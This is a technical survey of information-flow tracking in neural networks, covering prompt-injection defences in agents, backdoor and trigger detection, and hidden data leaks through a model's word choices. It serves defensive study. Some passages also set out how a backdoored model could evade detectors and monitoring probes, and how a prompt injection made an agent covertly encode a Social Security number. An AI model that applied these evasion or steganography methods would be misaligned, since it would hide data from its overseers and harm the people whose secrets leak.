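More generally, if p is the probability of the chosen token, the gradient of its log-probability contains a factor of 1 − p, so it shrinks as p approaches 1. The Fisher signal in Geometric Information Flow shrinks in the same way. Values of p near 1 are common in practice. In about a fifth of its answers, Qwen3-8B gave the words it chose an average probability above 99%. Removal works better for confident answers but fails when the prompt contains the same content twice, because the model can still produce the same answer from the remaining copy.

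A high measurement doesn't prove that the input affects the output either. An attention head may attend to a token whose value it then multiplies by zero, or another head may cancel the first head's output. Xu and colleagues checked all these results in Lean. They conclude that a tool that drops labels based on such evidence can offer only a statistical guarantee.

### A threshold with a known miss rate

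Sightline measures how strongly each attention head reads each placeholder while the model produces its answer. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per placeholder. A logistic regression trained on examples with known answers combines them into one score. It can learn that strong reading by certain heads indicates that the model did *not* use the text.

The tool then needs a threshold so that it can drop labels with lower scores. Suppose the defender has 999 independent groups of programs and picks one true flow at random from each. To miss at most 1% of true flows, the defender sorts the 999 scores and uses the tenth lowest as the threshold. If a true flow from a new group is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, it has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of falling below the threshold.

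The method, known as conformal prediction, works for any score, though a bad score leads to fewer dropped labels. It depends on exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the statistics. The 1% miss rate is an average over all cases, so the rate for a particular kind of case can be higher.

### Sightline's results

Xu and colleagues trained the tool on older data and tested it on programs from 2,103 families of public repositories, where a family is a repository and its copies. They used four open models, with 4,918 placeholder–answer pairs for each. A language model invented plausible values for the placeholders because real ones were not available. Three other language models decided whether each answer visibly reflected each value.

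The table shows the range over the four models. The accuracy measure, Macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for used and unused placeholders, so a tool that reports every placeholder as used scores only about 47. The last two rows give the percent probability that a true flow scores above a false one, which would be 50 for guessing.

| Test | Sightline | Geometric Information Flow | Removal | Replacement |
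|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Macro-F1) | 81.1–86.7 | 59.6–67.8 | 75.2–78.8 | 78.7–80.5 |
| False flows dropped at 1% misses (%) | 43.9–65.6 | 0.6–12.1 | 13.2–18.9 | 15.0–22.2 |
| Most confident fifth of outputs | 90.9–96.0 | 62.5–75.3 | 84.2–88.9 | 87.3–90.1 |
| Content present three times | 99.0–100.0 | 62.6–73.7 | 54.0–68.8 | 88.3–91.8 |

The other signals were weak where the theory predicted. The best competing method on each model, usually one based on attention, dropped 22.4–37.7% of the false flows at the same miss rate. With its threshold calibrated on the older data, Sightline dropped 43.8–60.1% of the false flows in a different collection of programs and still missed about 1% of the true ones. In a check that didn't depend on the judgement of other models, the researchers planted unique names, numbers and web addresses in prompts. Sightline reported all 476 flows in which the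 answer repeated the planted value.

A method's miss rate can still be much higher for some outputs than it is on average. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B, the researchers set every method to miss 5% of true flows overall. In the most confident fifth of outputs, Sightline missed 10.1% of true flows and Geometric Information Flow missed 27.4%. A defender can instead set a separate threshold for each level of confidence. When the target was a miss rate below 1%, this approach met it in every fifth.

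The agent test used 120 steps by a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo, with a target miss rate of 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, while the next-best method removed 38.3% and the others at most 15.7%. Xu and colleagues then blocked any action that had side effects and carried an untrusted label, which stopped all 34 attack actions.

The theory only partly covers hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with another mechanism for passing information between tokens. One of the four models was a hybrid with attention in only 4 of its 42 layers, and Sightline did worst on it.

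### Why the two papers disagree

Geometric Information Flow looks excellent in one paper and poor in the other, partly because the papers test it differently. Štorek and colleagues rank the tokens that influenced one action and check whether attack text is near the top. All those tokens share the same output probabilities, and therefore the same Fisher matrix F. If the model is confident, their scores mostly shrink together, which leaves the ranking largely unchanged. Xu and colleagues compare scores across thousands of different answers, so a decisive input to a confident answer may score lower than a trivial input to an uncertain one.

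The papers also define flow differently. Geometric Information Flow measures local flow, which is how much a slight change to the input changes the output. Sightline tries to predict visible use, which means that the answer repeats the content, transforms it, or gives a decision based on it. A document that settles a yes-or-no question is visibly used even if a slight change to it would leave the answer just as certain.

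This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On the AgentDojo benchmark, which both papers used, Xu and colleagues report that Sightline scored 84.6% at detecting executed attacks and that none of the seven competing methods exceeded 73.6%. Štorek and colleagues report a much higher 91% for their own method, although the two groups selected and scored the runs differently. Each group also wrote its own versions of its competitors' methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

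### The small network again

In the small backdoored network y = x + ReLU(2s + 2t − 3), the gradient of y with respect to the secret s is 2 when the ReLU unit is on and 0 when it is off.

| s | t | Gradient of y with respect to s | Change in y if s flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | rises by 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | falls by 1 |

Like the local label rule for ReLU, the gradient misses a real flow in the third row, because a slight increase in s leaves the unit off. If a softmax followed y, the score from Geometric Information Flow would also be exactly zero. The theorem would still be correct. A random change to s with a standard deviation of 0.1 would switch the unit on only if the change exceeded 0.5, which happens about three times in ten million.

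Flipping s gives the right answer in both rows with t = 1. Neither flipping s nor the gradient shows anything when t = 0. The clean twin, with −5 in place of −3, has a zero in every row of both columns. The analyst has to try an input that contains the trigger to tell the two networks apart by any of these measurements.

Averaging over ordinary inputs doesn't help much. Suppose s is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the trigger appears independently in one input in a million. An observer who knows x and t learns the whole bit when t = 1 and nothing otherwise, so the average leak is

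I(S; Y | X, T) = (1/1,000,000) × 1 + (999,999/1,000,000) × 0 = 0.000001 bits.

An attacker who can set t to 1 gets the full bit every time. Yet this network would easily pass a policy that allows an average leak of up to a thousandth of a bit. An analyst who estimated the leak from 10,000 random inputs would have only about a 1% chance of including the trigger.

### Honest weights and malicious ones

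The experiments with Geometric Information Flow and Sightline all used models whose weights had not been tampered with. The attacks were in the input text, and nobody had trained the models to defeat the measurement. Any conclusions about backdoored models are therefore inferences from these experiments.

An attacker who controls the weights could make the gradient and Fisher signals much weaker by multiplying the output matrix W by a large constant. This makes the model nearly certain of its most likely token without changing which token that is. A tester might notice such confidence in everyday use, so a careful attacker would train the model to be this confident only when the trigger is present.

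The attention bound would still hold, because it applies to any weights. But the bound multiplies attention by constants that depend on those weights, and an attacker could combine very low attention with very large values. An attacker could also pass the secret through an intermediate token, but Sightline records only what the output positions read directly. On Qwen3-8B, these direct reads accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing a placeholder.

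A hidden leak may not count as a flow in Sightline's training data. Judges looking for visible use of the secret would probably find none in a TrojanStego model's reply, so Sightline would learn to drop the secret's label.

The calibration is also unreliable for backdoors, because an attacker chooses when to use the trigger, so triggered cases are not exchangeable with the defender's samples. Even if they were, they could be too rare to noticeably change the average miss rate. If one true flow in a million is a triggered leak, missing every such leak adds only 0.0001 percentage points to a tool's miss rate. The claimed 1% miss rate would still hold even though the backdoor worked every time. Calibrating on triggered cases would solve this, but the defender would first have to know the trigger.

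These measurements may still be useful after something has gone wrong. If an agent takes a strange action, ranking the tokens that influenced it could help identify the trigger, much as it helps identify an injected command. Removing tokens to see whether the action changes seems the most dependable method, provided the analyst also removes any copies of them.

A defender can also use the measurement in a way that makes its mistakes less dangerous. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a model's response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. If the estimate wrongly leaves out an important message, the new response may be worse, but it cannot draw on that message because the model does not receive it the second time. This holds even if the weights are malicious, except that the choice of which messages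 to keep may depend on the ones left out and so reveal a little about them.

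## Finding a dormant trigger

In the small backdoored network y = x + ReLU(2s + 2t − 3), no information flows from the secret s to the output unless someone supplies the trigger t, so even a precise tracker finds no flow when the trigger is absent.

A defender can get around this in two ways. One is to reason about all inputs at once, including those that contain the trigger. This can produce a proof, but so far only for small networks, and only of a property that someone has specified. The other is to search the model for traces of the hidden behaviour, such as unusual weights. This works on larger models but gives weaker evidence.

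### Computing with ranges

Interval analysis runs a network on ranges instead of single numbers. To add two ranges, it adds the lower ends together and the upper ends together. Multiplying by a weight scales both ends, and swaps them if the weight is negative. ReLU replaces any negative end with zero. If the starting ranges cover every possible input, the final range covers every possible output.

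Suppose s and t can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Step | Backdoored network | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| 2s + 2t | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| After adding the bias | [−3, 1] | [−5, −1] |
| After ReLU | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |

The twin's hidden unit stays off for every s and t, so the ranges prove noninterference, which the labels could not do. In the backdoored network, the range extends above zero, so the analysis cannot rule out a leak.

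This does not yet prove that the network leaks, because ranges can be too wide. If s lies between 0 and 1, interval analysis puts ReLU(s) − ReLU(s) between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Gate-level tracking makes the same error with a XOR a.

An analyst can often narrow the ranges by splitting the inputs into cases. When t is at most 0.5, the hidden unit's input is at most 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, so the unit stays off and there is no leak. That leaves values of t above 0.5. At t = 1, setting s to 0 and then 1 gives x and x + 1, which is a real violation, so the analyst has found the trigger without having seen it in use.

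*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) uses splitting to check whether a classification depends on a sensitive input. Its example is a tiny network that decides on credit applications from the amount requested and the applicant's age. The network denies large requests from older people, but age doesn't affect its other decisions. A large request therefore acts much like a trigger, because it makes the output depend on age.

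The network has four hidden ReLU units, so there are 2⁴ = 16 on-off combinations. Checking every combination would be impractical in a large network, so the tool, Libra, splits the range of amounts until at most two units could be either on or off within each part. It never splits the range of ages, because it has to compare applicants of different ages who request the same amount. Libra then works backwards from the two decisions to find which applicants receive each one.

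In the example, Libra proves that age makes no difference for amounts below 0.54 and finds that it does between 0.54 and 0.75. It leaves the top quarter of the range unresolved because the splits there have reached the smallest size the user allowed. An attacker's trigger might well lie in such a region. Urban and colleagues point out that the analysis does not address whether a dependence is intended or accidental.

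### Comparing two copies

A more general method is self-composition, the two-copy comparison introduced earlier. For the small network, with secrets s and s′ in the two copies, a solver looks for values that satisfy

ReLU(2s + 2t − 3) ≠ ReLU(2s′ + 2t − 3).

If the solver assumes that a ReLU is on or off, the unit becomes a linear formula. Once it has done this for every unit, standard methods for linear equations and inequalities can solve the rest quickly. The small network has one unit in each copy, so there are four combinations. If both units are off, the outputs are equal. If the first is on and the second is off, the solver finds s = 1, s′ = 0 and t = 1, which is a leak. In the twin, no allowed input turns either unit on.

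The number of combinations doubles with every unit. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that checking noninterference for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. Loosely, anyone can quickly confirm a leak when given the two inputs that expose it, but no known method quickly proves the absence of leaks in every network, and most researchers doubt one exists. This is the worst case, and some networks may be easy to check. Wurm also showed that the problem is as hard as deciding whether two networks compute the same function, so existing tools for comparing networks can check noninterference without modification.

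Practical tools must also handle borderline decisions, which can break strict noninterference, as in the earlier postcode example. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) therefore ignores uncertain decisions. It requires only that if the network gives its decision a probability above some threshold, changing the sensitive input must not change that decision. To check this, the method joins two copies of the network, replaces softmax with an approximation made of straight-line segments, and passes the result to Marabou, an existing verifier.

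The networks had up to 50 neurons and were trained on public datasets. One predicted credit risk from German data, and another predicted reoffending from the COMPAS dataset.

| Network | Sensitive input | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Gender | 50% | proved independent | 10 seconds |
| German credit | Age | 50% | proved independent | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 50% | counterexample | 7 seconds |
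| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 50% | counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 99% | counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 99.9% | proved independent | 171 minutes |

The last two rows show how much the choice of threshold matters. The COMPAS network would pass a rule that considers only decisions made with over 99.9% confidence, but ethnicity can change some decisions it makes with over 99% confidence. An attacker who knew the threshold could perhaps keep a backdoor's effects below it.

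### Bounding the difference between runs

Analysing two runs of a network separately can lose information about how similar they are. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and each input changes by at most 0.001 between the runs. The unit's output lies between 0 and 2 in both runs, so subtracting one range from the other shows only that the outputs differ by at most 2. Tracking the difference directly shows that they differ by at most 0.002.

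*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier tool, RaVeN, combines both kinds of range. In the clean twin, t and the bias are the same in both copies, so they cancel, and the difference before ReLU is 2(s − s′), which lies between −2 and 2. The separate ranges show that both units have negative inputs, so both output 0 and the difference after ReLU is 0. The tool needs the difference to avoid wide ranges and the separate values to determine what each ReLU does.

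Such bounds can still cause false alarms. SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, reduces these false alarms by considering separately the cases where a unit's value is higher in the first run and where it is higher in the second. They tested it on 817 problems, including aircraft collision avoidance and traffic-sign recognition, and it solved more of them than methods that split on a unit's value in one run. SABRE is still incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a property that holds.

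Athavale and some of the same colleagues also moved to bounding differences in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026). Their tool, TwoSafe, checks global robustness, which requires that a small change to any input in a given region not change a confident decision. TwoSafe's bounds record which values depend on the same inputs, so a − a comes out as 0. The tool represents a ReLU exactly if the unit is always on or always off, and approximates it otherwise.

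| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | Largest change to each input | Confidence threshold | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90% | 0.7 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 99% | 182 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70% | 6,742 seconds |
| Human activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% | 2.5 seconds |

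The 2024 tool ran out of memory on the activity network. TwoSafe reached no verdict on the particle network within two hours at thresholds of 60% to 80%, and its proofs for the collision-avoidance network cover only part of that network's input space. A weaker rule, which counts a changed decision only if the network is confident in both runs, made some of the unresolved cases provable.

These are large advances for proofs about pairs of runs, but the property is poorly suited to backdoors. The activity network's inputs range from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.01 is tiny. A trigger can change an input by far more, and the proof does not cover changes that large.

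### Proving that no trigger exists

A classifier's output should depend on its input, so finding that dependence does not reveal a backdoor. A trigger is a fixed change that works on many inputs. To rule out a backdoor, a defender therefore has to determine whether any fixed change leads to the attacker's chosen answer on every input it is applied to.

Wurm proved that this is a level harder than checking robustness, at least when the trigger consists of values from a fixed list, such as pixels with 256 shades. If a widely held conjecture is true, no general method can answer the question with a reasonable number of ordinary robustness checks. A three-by-three-pixel greyscale patch has 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹, possible patterns, and each would need its own check over all the images.

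Verifiers can make progress by proving weaker guarantees. Wurm describes a verifier by Pham and Sun that combines interval-style bounds with random sampling to certify that no trigger of a given shape succeeds more often than a given rate. The guarantee does not cover triggers of other shapes, such as a filter over the whole picture.

Network size is the more immediate obstacle. Childress and colleagues estimate that beyond roughly 10 million parameters, verifiers either run out of time or produce bounds too loose to be useful. Language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that exact verification is possible for networks built from piecewise-linear operations such as ReLU, but that tools often use approximate bounds to save time. The proof may also not hold for the deployed model. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues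 that the computer running the network can use different arithmetic from what the verifier assumes.

### Following the paths that a trigger uses

The second approach looks for signs that a backdoor leaves inside the model, instead of trying to cover every input. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to tracking information flow. The network it studies classifies records of internet traffic as benign or malicious, and has 121 inputs, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights.

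The researchers planted a trigger in 1% of about 1.9 million records. Packets carry a counter called time-to-live, whose highest value in each record was normally between 62 and 64. The researchers set this highest value to 66 in the chosen records and relabelled the malicious ones as benign. The trained network identified 91.34% of malicious records without the trigger but only 5.19% of those with it.

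For any single record, a ReLU network acts as a linear formula, so each input's contribution to the result is its value multiplied by its gradient. In the small backdoored network, the trigger contributes 2 × 1 = 2 when s and t are both 1, and nothing when t is 0. To find the trigger, Høyheim and colleagues computed all 121 contributions for every record that the network called benign, then grouped records with similar contributions.

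The records fell into two groups. All 3,233 records in the smaller group had a time-to-live of 66, compared with only three of the 38,642 in the larger group. Time-to-live was also the input whose contribution differed most between the groups. An analyst would then have to judge whether the difference was suspicious.

To remove the backdoor, the researchers traced active paths, which are chains of connections from an input to the output through units that are switched on. They found the paths that the suspicious group often used and zeroed the first weight on each, which led from the time-to-live input. The network then identified 90.91% of malicious records with or without the trigger. In a second experiment, a trigger that used two inputs reduced accuracy on malicious records from 90.91% to zero, and the repair restored it to 90.48%.

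This selection of paths is a form of slicing, a debugging technique that reduces a program to the statements that affect a chosen result. A slice of a neural network keeps the units and connections that contribute most to an output. Like the local label rule for ReLU, an active path tracks real flow, but only on the inputs the analyst runs. The grouping step is statistical because it relies on triggered records being similar to each other and different from the rest.

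The method therefore needs data that already contains the trigger. That is realistic if the victim trained on a poisoned dataset and kept it, but not if they downloaded a finished model. Høyheim and colleagues also say it cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting. They tested it on one synthetic dataset with triggers they had planted themselves, and the two-input trigger stood out less clearly than the single-input one.

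### A direction for the trigger

A backdoor may also show up as a consistent shift in a model's activations. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked for such a shift in transformer-based image classifiers. They ran each model on the same pictures with and without the trigger and averaged the differences in activations. At a given layer, this average is a vector r, which they treat as the direction of the trigger.

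They then changed the weights so that the layers could no longer write anything in that direction. With r scaled to length 1, each relevant weight matrix W becomes

W_new = W − rrᵀW.

Across 33 backdoored models, this reduced the trigger's average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The method failed on one of the three datasets against an attack that blended a faint picture into the whole image. In the opposite test, adding the direction to the activations of clean images made the models give the attacker's chosen answer 93.7% of the time.

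Removing the direction removes the behaviour and adding it produces the behaviour, which is strong evidence that the direction carries the trigger's effect. But finding the direction required pairs of images with and without the trigger. The method therefore explains a backdoor that somebody has already found, and Karayalçin and colleagues do not present it as a defence.

They also tried a test that uses only the weights. A stealthy backdoor may create a shortcut, in which an early layer writes almost directly to the score of the attacker's chosen class. The test measures how well the early layers' weights line up with each class's score, as a rough estimate of how much information could flow along that direct route. It flags the model if one class is a statistical outlier.

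The test takes about a minute per model and needs no images. It easily found triggers that slightly warp the picture or reduce its number of colours. Another nearly invisible trigger was borderline, and the test failed completely on visible patches. Earlier defences for these models tend to work on patches and fail on diffuse triggers, so it might be useful to combine them with this test.

### Classifying models by their weights

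In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) detect backdoors without tracking information flow. They train a simple classifier on the weights of models known to be clean or backdoored. If all the models started from the same public model, they first subtract its weights. They then rescale the values and keep the 1,000 individual weights that best separate the two groups.

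Two models trained from different random starting points may contain the same hidden units in a different order, so the weight in a given position can play a different role in each. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the weights in each layer by size. This loses information about how units connect, but on one set of image classifiers it raised the detection score from 0.44 to 0.90. The score is the probability that a random backdoored model is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

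In five rounds of the TrojAI competition, the method scored between 0.89 and 1.00. It scored 0.52 in a sixth round, where the test models and their triggers differed from those in the training set. The method usually needs about 50 labelled models of the same design, and a defender can make that many small classifiers but hardly that many large language models.

Nobody knows exactly what the classifier recognises. Huster and colleagues found that the overall sizes of the weights in clean and backdoored models overlapped heavily, even though one might expect a backdoored model to need larger weights to react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier could still extract some information from the sizes. They also suspect that a model with more spare capacity can hide a backdoor while changing its weights less.

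High scores in a competition can also be misleading because backdoors are presumably much rarer among the models that people download than among the test models. Suppose one downloaded model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 downloaded models, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

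Attackers can also design a backdoor to avoid the detectors they know about, and some kinds of backdoor are provably undetectable by any efficient detector.

### Reconstructing the trigger

In the TrojAI round where the weight classifier failed, one method scored above 0.8 using trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that makes the model misbehave. Trigger inversion is closer to checking information flow than to recognising a statistical pattern, because it produces a pair of inputs that anyone can run to see the effect.

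For a patch on an image x, the search adjusts a mask m, which determines where the patch goes, and a pattern d, which determines what it looks like:

x_new = (1 − m) · x + m · d.

The search looks for a patch that makes the model give a chosen answer for many images, with a penalty for large patches. It usually follows gradients, so it can stall where they are zero. In the small backdoored network, the gradients for s and t are zero when t is 0. Failing to find a trigger does not prove that there is none.

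Text is harder to search because words cannot change gradually. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. A defender examining a sentiment classifier knows that the attacker wants to turn "positive" into "negative" or the reverse. For a language model that writes freely, the defender has to guess the harmful output as well as the trigger.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

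Trigger inversion can also find triggers in legitimate models, so finding one does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched for triggers in 54 legitimate models from trusted sources, 40 for images and 14 for text. They found at least one in every model and 315 in total.

In a standard image classifier from the official PyTorch website, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model give one particular wrong answer for 93.82% of 50,000 test images. By comparison, a patch that attackers had planted in another model covered 4.6% of the picture. In a sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of test reviews from positive to negative. All 14 text models had triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time.

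The total of 315 depends on a generous definition, under which Tao and colleagues accepted any trigger no larger than those in published attacks of the same kind. One kind of attack replaces half of the picture with part of another image. A classifier's change of answer is hardly surprising in that case, but it is harder to dismiss when the trigger is a small patch.

The training data seems to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random 80% samples of the same dataset. A trigger found in one model worked on the others between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time. The models had probably learned the same superficial associations, such as linking a class to a colour common in its images.

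Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 of the unplanted triggers, so a defender who treated every alarm as proof would accuse many innocent developers. Tao and colleagues found a patch trigger with a success rate above 75% in every one of 20 clean models trained on small pictures. By the likelihood test used earlier for flow rules, finding such a patch is no evidence that somebody planted it. Counting only smaller patches would not fix this, because the patch they found in the PyTorch model was smaller than the planted one.

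Other kinds of trigger are more informative. The warping triggers that the same search found in those 20 models had an average success rate of only 31.5%, and none reached 50%. A warping trigger that works almost every time would therefore be much better evidence of tampering. A scanner could account for this by comparing each trigger with those the same search finds in clean models of a similar design.

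No formal verifier, however powerful, could prove that any of those 20 clean models lacks effective patch triggers, because all 20 have them.

A trigger that nobody planted is still a weakness, since anyone with a copy of the model and a few sample inputs can search for it. Removing such triggers can make the model less accurate. Tao and colleagues examined models trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. At the strongest training setting, the patch needed to fool the model became too large to count as a trigger, but accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 75.80% to 56.13%.

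## Data leaks hidden in the weights

A hidden leak may carry either data from the prompt or training data stored in the weights. A leak of prompt data can work on ordinary inputs, so a defender may have no trigger to find.

### Two summarisers with the same label

Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise confidential board minutes that contain a password. A malicious model could write a summary as accurate as an ordinary model's, but with words chosen to encode the password for an outsider who knows how to read it. Information flow tracking would label both models' summaries "confidential", because both depend on the minutes.

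The label is enough if the company never lets labelled text leave its owner's domain. People allowed to read the minutes learn nothing new from a hidden password, and software outside the model can stop the text from going anywhere else without examining its wording, however malicious the weights are.

However, companies often want summaries to share. Somebody reads the summary, sees nothing sensitive and declassifies it, which removes the label. That person judges only what the text means, so they miss the password encoded in the choice of synonyms.

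Meier and colleagues tested how much their TrojanStego models could leak in this way. In their detailed tables, an outsider could recover a complete 32-bit secret from 87% of replies when the secret was new but the model had seen the prompt in training, and from 56% when both were new. A majority vote over three replies recovered the secret between 87% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Their headline figures are more favourable to the attacker, at 87% for held-out prompts and over 97% with the majority vote.

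Three reviewers who knew that some replies might come from a compromised model judged about 80% of single replies correctly by majority vote, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Odd spellings and capital letters made some of the compromised replies recognizable. Meier and colleagues still consider the leak hard to notice, since a real reader would have no reason to look for it. After further training on about 1,500 clean examples, the models no longer transmitted any complete secret.

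### How much a reply can hide

The more freely a model can choose its words, the more data it can hide in a reply. If a reply has 100 places where either of two words would do equally well, it can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, so the word choices can carry 100 bits. A leaking model makes these choices according to the secret instead of at random, as a normal model would. It needs only 32 of the 100 places to encode a 32-bit secret.

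More generally, if x is the public part of the prompt, S the secret and Y the reply, then

I(S; Y | x) ≤ H(Y | x).

The reply cannot reveal more information about the secret than there is uncertainty about the reply itself. A word choice can hide less information when the model strongly prefers one option. If a model choosing between two words normally picks one of them nine times out of ten, and the text must keep its usual word frequencies, that choice can hold about 0.47 bits, and 100 such choices can hold about 47 bits.

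A defender can limit how much data each answer leaks by restricting the output. A yes-or-no answer holds at most one bit, and a choice from ten fixed options holds at most about 3.3 bits. But an attacker who sees 32 yes-or-no answers may still collect 32 bits. The restriction also doesn't suit summaries, which have to be free text to be of much use.

### Measuring flow from the secret alone

The summary ought to depend on most of the minutes but not on the password. A defender could therefore label only the password and test for noninterference, by changing it while keeping everything else fixed. With white-box access, the defender can take a reply y and compute

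log₂ [p(y | x, s) / p(y | x, s′)],

which is the number of bits of evidence that the reply gives for the password s over another password s′. For an ideal honest summariser the answer would always be zero.

Real models don't meet this standard, even when nobody has tampered with them. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) used much the same comparison to attack a model. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B a four-digit PIN, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked it for lists of random even numbers. They threw away every list that contained the PIN or anything close to it. Using about 20 of the remaining lists, they identified the right PIN among all 10,000 possibilities in 24 of 50 cases. In a simpler test with five options, accuracy fell to chance when they asked for numbers from 1 to 10, because the model then gave nearly the same list every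 time.

Commercial models leak too, even to an attacker who sees only their text. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. Their highest recovery rate for four-digit secrets was 82%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but on two of the models they did no better than chance at that length. The researchers attribute the leak largely to suppression, meaning that a model avoids the digits it is supposed to protect.

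It is unclear whether stricter confidentiality instructions reduce leaks. When Fairoze and colleagues replaced a one-line instruction with a detailed policy, their accuracy in recovering each digit of the secret from Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 5% to 64%. In the five-option test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, stricter wording lowered accuracy from 79% to as little as 44%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing. The two groups used different models, prompts and ways of reading the secret, any of which could explain the different results.

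Models can leak words and private facts as well as numbers. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a model told to hide the word "patience" wrote a story about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. Fairoze and colleagues also trained a classifier to infer private facts, such as health conditions, from routine replies. Its true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 32 percentage points. The gap was only 6 points for a language model that judged whether the text gave the fact away, which is roughly what a person does when declassifying summaries.

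Finding some flow from the secret does not show that anybody altered the model. The amount of flow might be more informative. A TrojanStego model can reveal 32 bits in one reply, whereas Qwen3-8B usually needed many lists to reveal a PIN, which contains about 13 bits. A defender could flag models that reveal unusually many bits per reply. An attacker could evade this by leaking a fraction of a bit at a time, which would look like the leakage of an unaltered model. Neither Bhardwaj and colleagues nor Fairoze and colleagues tested deliberately altered models, so their results don't show where to set the threshold.

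The test also requires a secret that the summary can do without, which rules out, for example, a planned merger that the minutes discuss.

An attacker may not need to alter the weights to make a model leak data. Fairoze and colleagues used prompt injection to make an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 encode a nine-digit US Social Security number in its output. They recovered the whole number in about 74% of trials, whereas asking for it directly never worked.

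### Comparing with a trusted model

If the suspect summariser is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the defender can compare it with the original. A difference in their outputs doesn't prove there is a leak, because harmless fine-tuning changes outputs too. In the example with 100 free choices, a leak doesn't even shift the word frequencies if the bits of the secrets look random, because the leaking model picks each word half the time, as a model without the leak does.

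Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, calculated how small the shift can be when a model always picks its most likely word. Suppose the two most likely words have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and the hidden message requires the second. By their formula, the smallest change that makes the second word the most likely has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.04 bits, far below what they expect from ordinary fine-tuning. The argument is sound for small payloads, but they apply the same figure to a model that hides 10 bits per word, which seems too optimistic for the attacker. Hiding 10 bits requires a choice among 1,024 words, and at most three words can each have a 30% probability.

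Comparing activations worked better. Probes are simple models trained to read a piece of information from another model's activations. In the later layers, probes trained to recover the secret were up to 33% more accurate on the altered models than on the originals. Scrambling the hidden message so that nobody could decode it from the output usually did not remove this difference. However, in *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained leaking models to evade such probes, then restored detection by using test prompts that all followed one template.

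A leak may also depend on a trigger. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes models that normally protect private information but disclose more of it when the prompt begins with a particular word. A trusted copy of the original model can help find such a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a test that often recovers part of the trigger from the difference between the original weights and the suspect model's, without running the suspect model. An attacker who knew about the test could use training to remove this signal without weakening the backdoor.

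A simpler option for a defender with a trusted model is to have it paraphrase the summary before release. Meier and colleagues expect substantial paraphrasing to destroy the messages their models hide. The trusted model should see only the summary, because it might leak something from the minutes if it saw them too. A message hidden in the summary's choice of facts, rather than its wording, would probably survive.

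### Why one record's label reaches every weight

Training mixes data even more thoroughly than attention does. It usually works through the records in small batches. If θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and B for the number of records in a batch, one step computes

θ_new = θ − η · (1/B) · Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ; θ),

where ∇L(zᵢ; θ) is the gradient of the error on record zᵢ. Each new weight depends on a sum over the whole batch, so it receives the labels of every record in it.

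Suppose only one training record has a label. The step that uses this record puts the label on every weight the record helps to update. The next step computes its gradients from those weights, so any weights still without the label soon receive it too. Information about a record can also reach a weight that the record doesn't change, which is called an implicit flow. For example, if a ReLU unit is off for that record, the record's gradient for the unit's weights is zero, and that zero is itself information about the record.

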